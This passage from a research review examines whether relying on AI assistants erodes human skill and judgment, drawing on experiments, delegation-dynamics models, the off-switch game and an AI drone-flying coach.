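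This evidence comes from ordinary work, which makes it more relevant to long-term use than a 10-minute experiment, but it covers one type of work at one company, and the outages were not a planned test of skill. Tsipursky suggests that support agents learn because they adapt a suggestion, see how the customer reacts and then handle the next case. A student who copies a solution gets none of this feedback. No experiment has tested this explanation. Another difference is that the agents received examples of good replies they could reuse, while the students received solutions to problems that would not come up again in the same form.

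Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no harm to later work without AI in a randomised experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants had to diagnose a company's problem from several documents and explain a solution to their boss. AI help raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among those with more. When everyone then answered further questions without AI, previous AI users did no worse than the others, and previous AI users with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations.

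However, the follow-up questions were about the same case, covering the root cause of the problem and details from the documents. The experiment shows that people remembered and understood what they had worked on with the AI, but not that they could solve the next case alone. Cruces and colleagues also found that people who relied heavily on the AI did well on the main task even with little effort, but did much better on the follow-up only if they had also put sustained effort into the task. Participants chose how much effort to make, so this finding has the same weakness as the patterns among the programmers, though it is consistent with them.

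Trattner cites another experiment, in which Karny and colleagues had people make a series of decisions in a changing situation. The AI improved people's results while they had it, and afterwards the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor any lasting benefit. Even direct help with a task, then, does not inevitably harm people's skills.

It is less clear whether people who have lost a skill recover it through practice. None of these experiments had people practice without AI and then tested them again. The Polish doctors regularly worked without AI during the study, so if the AI caused their decline, that amount of practice was not enough to prevent it. If the cause was reduced attention, more practice may not be the right remedy.

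### Knowing whether the result is what one wanted

When an AI doesn't know the objective, the most important skill for its user is judging whether its output, either advice or finished work, is what they wanted. This skill is different from the ability to do the task. A traveller may forget how to plan an efficient route and still recognise a trip they would enjoy. But doing the task probably trains part of this judgment. Someone who has planned many trips can see from an itinerary that the afternoon will be exhausting.

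Most studies of skill loss measure how well people do a task themselves, such as solving fractions or finding adenomas, and not how well they check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin's questions about finding errors come closest. They included these questions because people who supervise an AI need to notice when its code is wrong. The gap between people with and without AI was largest on these questions, which suggests that people who leave the work to an AI may become worse at checking it. But the quiz only used errors that anyone would count as errors. It did not test whether people would notice a program that runs perfectly but isn't what its user had in mind.

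Other experiments show that people often fail to catch an AI's mistakes while they are using it. Tsipursky describes one with 758 consultants that included a business problem chosen because the AI could not solve it reliably. Consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct solution than those who did not. Trattner cites an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues in which an AI's imperfect fact-checks made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. These people had not necessarily lost any skill, since they might have judged well once the AI was gone.

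Rani and colleagues, also cited by Trattner, followed people who discussed claims with an AI over four weeks. Participants did not get measurably better at judging claims before receiving the AI's help, and their accuracy on new claims, tested right after they used the AI, declined. The study had no group without AI, so the decline may have had other causes, such as boredom.

Trattner proposes assigning people at random to different kinds of practice, waiting, and then having them judge new claims without AI. Researchers could adapt this to a hidden objective by having people spend several months planning trips with an adviser, with an agent or alone. Afterwards, everyone would choose between unfamiliar itineraries without help. These choices would be harder to score than judgments about claims, which are true or false. Only the traveller can say whether an itinerary was right, and perhaps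 only after taking the trip.

A loss of judgment could be hard to distinguish from a change of taste. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who always saw an algorithm's estimates began to imitate them. After a year of trips planned by an AI, a traveller may be happy with its choices because it has learned what they like, because they have come to like what it chooses, or because they no longer think about the alternatives, and they would give the AI the same rating in each case.

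## Models of performance and skill over time

In the main example of the off-switch game, the machine should ask the person if they err in fewer than about 22% of decisions, and otherwise act alone. If people's judgment gets worse when they stop practising, delegating decisions to the machine now also affects whether it should ask them later.

### When delegation makes asking less useful

In that example, acting at once is worth 1, and waiting for a person with error rate e is worth 1.396 − 1.791 × e. The error rates here are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

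Suppose a traveller who often plans trips misjudges 15% of an assistant's proposals. Waiting for the traveller's answer is then worth about 1.127, compared with 1 for acting at once, so the assistant should ask as long as the burden of answering is less than 0.127. The traveller hands everything over anyway, and after a year without practice misjudges 25% of proposals. Waiting is now worth about 0.948, which is 0.052 less than acting at once.

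At this point full delegation is the right choice for the next decision, but partly because a year of delegation made the traveller a worse judge. The traveller now gets 1 per decision and could have had 1.127. Suppose it takes 100 decisions at the lower value to get back to an error rate of 15%. The total loss is about 5.2, which the traveller recovers after 41 further decisions. Someone who expects fewer than 41 decisions after the first 100 should keep delegating.

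The result is different if the assistant used the year to learn the traveller's tastes. Suppose this reduces the standard deviation of its belief about a proposal's value from 2 to 0.5 and leaves the mean at 1:

| Assistant | Traveller's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of the objective | 15% | 1.127 | 1 |
| Unsure of the objective | 25% | 0.948 | 1 |
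| Has learned the objective | 15% | 0.853 | 1 |
| Has learned the objective | 25% | 0.752 | 1 |

An assistant that has learned the objective should act at once whether or not the traveller has stayed in practice. Even a traveller who never erred would add only 0.004 per decision, so losing the skill makes almost no difference.

The skill becomes useful again if the traveller's tastes change and the standard deviation returns to 2. If this affects one decision in 50, and the assistant notices and asks, the retained skill adds 0.127/50, or about 0.0025 per decision. Suppose the traveller could stay in practice by judging one routine proposal in ten. Each of these would lose 0.147, or about 0.015 averaged over all decisions, so the loss from practice would exceed the gain from the skill. This reasoning fails if the assistant does not notice the change, because it then never asks and the traveller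 has to recognise the bad trips without help.

### How small differences grow

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this feedback over a long series of similar tasks. A learner delegates a share p of the tasks to an AI and does the rest alone. The learner's skill s ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect unaided work, and the AI has a fixed skill a on the same scale. Work done at skill s falls short of perfection by (1 − s)². Skill and reliance then change at these rates:

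ds/dt = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − δps]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, skill grows with the share of tasks the learner does alone and with how much is left to learn. It decays with delegation, at a rate set by δ. In the second equation, reliance rises when the AI does better work than the learner would and falls otherwise, at a rate set by κ. The learner reacts only to current results.

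If the share of tasks delegated, p, never changes, skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + δp), wherever it starts. With δ = 2, someone who always delegates 10% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.82, and someone who always delegates half ends up with 0.33. When reliance depends on performance, the learner ends up in one of two stable states, either working alone with full skill or delegating everything with no skill.

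Which of these happens depends on the starting point. With the paper's default values (a = 0.5, δ = 2 and κ = 3), the boundary for a learner who starts with a skill of 0.4 is delegating about 24% of tasks. A learner who starts at 20% overtakes the AI while delegating only a quarter of the work. The AI then no longer looks better, so reliance falls to zero. If the learner starts at 30%, skill peaks at about 0.43 and then declines as reliance keeps growing.

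This second learner benefits at first, with an average starting shortfall of 0.327 compared with 0.36 without AI. In the long run the shortfall approaches 0.25, the same as the AI's, while a learner without AI would approach zero. Huang and Vishnoi prove that every learner who starts below the AI's skill and delegates some tasks gains at first and later falls behind where they would have been without AI. Learners who return to working alone eventually close this gap, but those who end up delegating everything do not.

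A better AI can make delegation more tempting and the long-run result worse. Without AI, the learner in the example would match an AI with a skill of 0.5 after 0.74 units of the model's time, but would need 5.1 units to match one with a skill of 0.8. Delegation can therefore look good for much longer. With the better AI, the boundary also drops below 11%, so the learner who delegated 20% of tasks and recovered with the worse AI ends up delegating everything. Their long-run shortfall is 0.04 with the better AI and zero with the worse one. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) uses the term "productivity paradox" for cases like this, in which a more proficient AI lowers productivity.

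The theorem depends on the assumption that practice eventually leads to perfect skill, so that a person working alone overtakes any imperfect AI. If practice could raise someone's skill only to 0.7 and the AI's skill were 0.8, delegating everything would always be better. Correspondence chess is probably such a case. The assumption is more plausible for judging whether a trip suits one's own tastes, where the AI may never judge as well as the person.

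The model also assumes accurate feedback on every task. Huang and Vishnoi show that more learners become dependent on the AI if they overestimate it. Overestimating it is a particular risk when the AI does not know the objective, because people may not notice that it has ignored one of their wishes.

The basic model does not include advice, since the learner either does each task alone or delegates it. One variant comes closer to advice by letting people learn from the AI's work while they delegate. With this change, the skill of someone who delegates everything rises above zero, but the two outcomes remain.

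Huang and Vishnoi also consider ways to help more people keep their skill, such as adding a penalty to each delegated task. A penalty of 0.05 makes an AI with a skill of 0.8 only as attractive as one with a skill of 0.7. The equations also imply that a strict limit on delegation would help people keep their skill. With the default values, anyone who delegates less than a third of tasks eventually overtakes the AI. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the limit has to be below one ninth of tasks, which would remove most of the AI's benefit.

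### Other models of the same feedback

*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) reaches a similar result for tools in general, using a model whose main variable is how often the tool is available. A well-trained person keeps their competence until the tool is available about 87% of the time. A person who has lost competence regains it only when availability falls below about 38%. Two people with the same access can therefore differ permanently because one learned the skill before getting the tool. Krakauer concludes that schools should teach arithmetic before calculators and programming before coding agents.

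*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which people copy whoever seems to be doing better. People who work alone earn more the more skilled they are, while AI users earn less as AI use spreads, because their work becomes too similar. The population can get stuck in widespread AI use if the first effect is strong enough compared with the second. In one example, most people switch to AI once its basic benefit exceeds 0.925, and they switch back only when it falls below 0.325. People who still work alone weaken this trap, because they stay in practice and their results remain attractive to copy. More varied AI output strengthens the trap, because it removes a reason to stop using AI.

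People in these models become dependent without planning to. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) instead models a decision-maker who weighs immediate productivity against the later loss of a worker's skill. This decision-maker can foresee the loss and still accept it, especially if someone else bears it. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies this model with a discount rate of 0.33 for a manager and 0.10 for a worker. At those rates, a permanent loss of one unit a year has a present value of about 3 units for the manager and 10 for the worker.

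### Measuring whether help preserves skill

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose four measures for telling these outcomes apart. They use the performance of the person alone (Q_H), the AI alone (Q_A) and the two together (Q_HA):

- The Cognitive Amplification Index is the team's gain over the better of the two alone, as a share of the latter's performance. A positive value means synergy.
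- The Dependency Ratio is Q_A/Q_HA.
- The Human Reliance Index is one minus the Dependency Ratio, so a higher value indicates a larger human contribution.
- The Human Cognitive Drift Rate is the change in Q_H per unit of time, which requires regular tests without AI.

In Di Santi and Florida's example, an engineer diagnoses 70% of faults correctly, an AI 80%, and the two together 92%. The amplification index is 0.12/0.80, or 0.15, and the dependency ratio is 0.87. They count this as amplification only if the engineer's unaided score does not fall over time.

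The drift rate is the most useful of the four because testing only the team can't reveal it. The dependency ratio is easier to misread because it measures how close the team's score is to the AI's, not who made the decisions. In the fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, people who saw the AI's probabilities made every decision themselves, yet the ratio would be 73.3/73.5, or 0.997.

Di Santi and Florida suggest maximising team performance, provided that unaided skill never declines. In the case of the assistant that had learned the traveller's tastes, this rule would require practice that isn't worth the effort. The rule suits skills that people will need again or that they value for their own sake.

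### A coach that aims at unaided performance

An AI can also aim to improve the person's future skill. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained an AI coach for people learning to race a simulated drone through gates. Unlike in an assistance game, the two sides have different goals. The learner wants to fly well now and is happy to accept help. The coach tries to maximize the Value of Independence, which is how well the learner would do from that moment on if all help stopped. The coach knows the objective of the race but has to infer the learner's skill.

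The coach helps by mixing the learner's commands with those of an expert program that already flies the course well:

executed command = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command

The coach continually adjusts the amount of help, λ, from 0 to 1 for each of the two steering controls separately. If the expert's command is 0.8 and the learner's is 0.2, the drone carries out 0.35 when λ is 0.25 and 0.65 when λ is 0.75. This is partial delegation because both sides steer and the learner does not approve the corrections.

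The coach learned when to help by practising on simulated learners. These are noisily rational, with errors that become rarer as their skill grows. After each success or failure, their skill may rise by one level, with probability

P(success) × α_S + P(failure) × α_F

where α_S and α_F are the chances of learning from a success and from a failure. Wang and colleagues assume that beginners learn most from success and that learning from failure increases with skill.

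For example, suppose help raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%. If a beginner improves with probability α_S = 0.3 after a success and α_F = 0.1 after a failure, help raises the beginner's chance of improving from 18% to 26%. For an advanced learner with the two values reversed, help lowers that chance from 22% to 14%, so the coach should step back and let this learner make mistakes.

During training, the coach's reward was the change in the simulated learner's skill, which is much easier to calculate than the Value of Independence. Wang and colleagues prove that if one coach makes improvement more likely than another does at every skill level, it also does at least as well on the original goal. The proof assumes that skill never falls and that more skilled learners do at least as well alone as less skilled ones.

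With real people, the coach estimates skill from how long the pilot takes to reach each gate and updates the estimate using Bayes' rule. It also has the pilot fly about every fourth lap without help, which gives a cleaner measurement. In Wang and colleagues' examples, a beginner got more help than a more skilled pilot, and the amount of help changed sharply near the gates, where crashes are most likely.

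The coach was tested with 33 people, most of whom had never flown a drone. Each person flew two laps alone, then 15 laps with a coach randomly assigned from three, then two more laps alone. One of the other coaches reduced its help on a fixed schedule. The third was a copilot that changed the person's commands only as much as needed to fly safely and finish the course. People controlled only the steering, and the software handled height and forward tilt.

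| Coach | Reduction in lap time | p-value | Fewer failures per lap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to build skill | 27.9% | 0.005 | 3.52 | below 0.001 |
| Fixed schedule | 11.3% | 0.21 | 2.00 | 0.027 |
| Copilot | 6.2% | 0.62 | 1.11 | 0.38 |

The people with the new coach clearly improved, but the evidence that it taught better than the other coaches is weak. The direct comparisons, with 11 people per group, all favoured the new coach, but none was statistically significant (p-values from 0.09 to 0.16). No group practised without a coach, so some or all of the improvement may have come from flying 15 laps. The final test came right after training, so it did not measure how much people remembered later.

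The experiment shows that people can improve while an AI shares the controls, so skill doesn't depend only on who carries out the actions. This method is harder to apply when the objective is hidden. The coach needs an expert to imitate and a score for unaided performance, and only the traveller is an expert on the traveller's tastes. A coach could still teach the traveller to plan routes or compare prices. It would also have to limit the harm from mistakes, because a badly planned holiday can't be repeated like a run in a simulator, where a crash does no damage.

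### What researchers have measured and what they assume

Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions:

| Model | Based on data | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Extended off-switch example | Nothing | The machine's belief and both error rates |
| Huang and Vishnoi | Nothing | The AI's skill and the speeds at which skill and reliance change |
| Krakauer | How fast unused skills decay | The values behind the 87% and 38% thresholds |
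| Di Santi and Florida's simulation | Nothing | How fast people learn and forget with and without AI |
| Wang and colleagues | Target times from a pilot study, and people's results before and after coaching | How beginners fly, and how success and failure change skill |

The evidence is strongest for the decay of unused skills. Krakauer fitted a curve to a meta-analysis of 53 studies and found that half of the eventual loss occurs within about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. But these figures describe people who stopped using a skill completely. Someone who reads and judges an AI's advice still gets some practice, and it is unclear how much that slows the decline.

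Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, estimated forgetting rates from studies of AI and other tools. For each of four fields, including school mathematics and colonoscopy, they chose the rate that reproduced a single result. They acknowledge that this leaves no data to test the model. Some of the results may also not reflect forgetting. The mathematics students in Turkey were learning new material, and the Polish doctors' lower detection rate in colonoscopies may have had other causes. Park and colleagues also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries, but they used data on internet use instead of delegation to AI.

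These uncertainties affect practical advice. Park and colleagues conclude that people who do 20% of tasks without AI would keep most of their capability, but in Huang and Vishnoi's model with δ = 2, someone who always does 20% of tasks alone ends up with a skill of only 0.11.

It is also uncertain whether real people have two stable outcomes. Krakauer notes that no study has measured competence, reliance and the effect of earlier learning together, and Frigerio and colleagues point out that existing experiments do not show whether short-term effects become lasting losses. Huang and Vishnoi show how to estimate their model's parameters, but only with made-up data. They propose recording how much people delegate over time and regularly giving them randomly chosen tasks without AI. If early reliance made no difference to later skill among people who started at the same level, that would count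 against their explanation.

Their method relies on an outside evaluator to score each task. When the AI does not know the objective, the person has to do the scoring, so a decline in the person's judgment would affect both the scores and the skill being tested.
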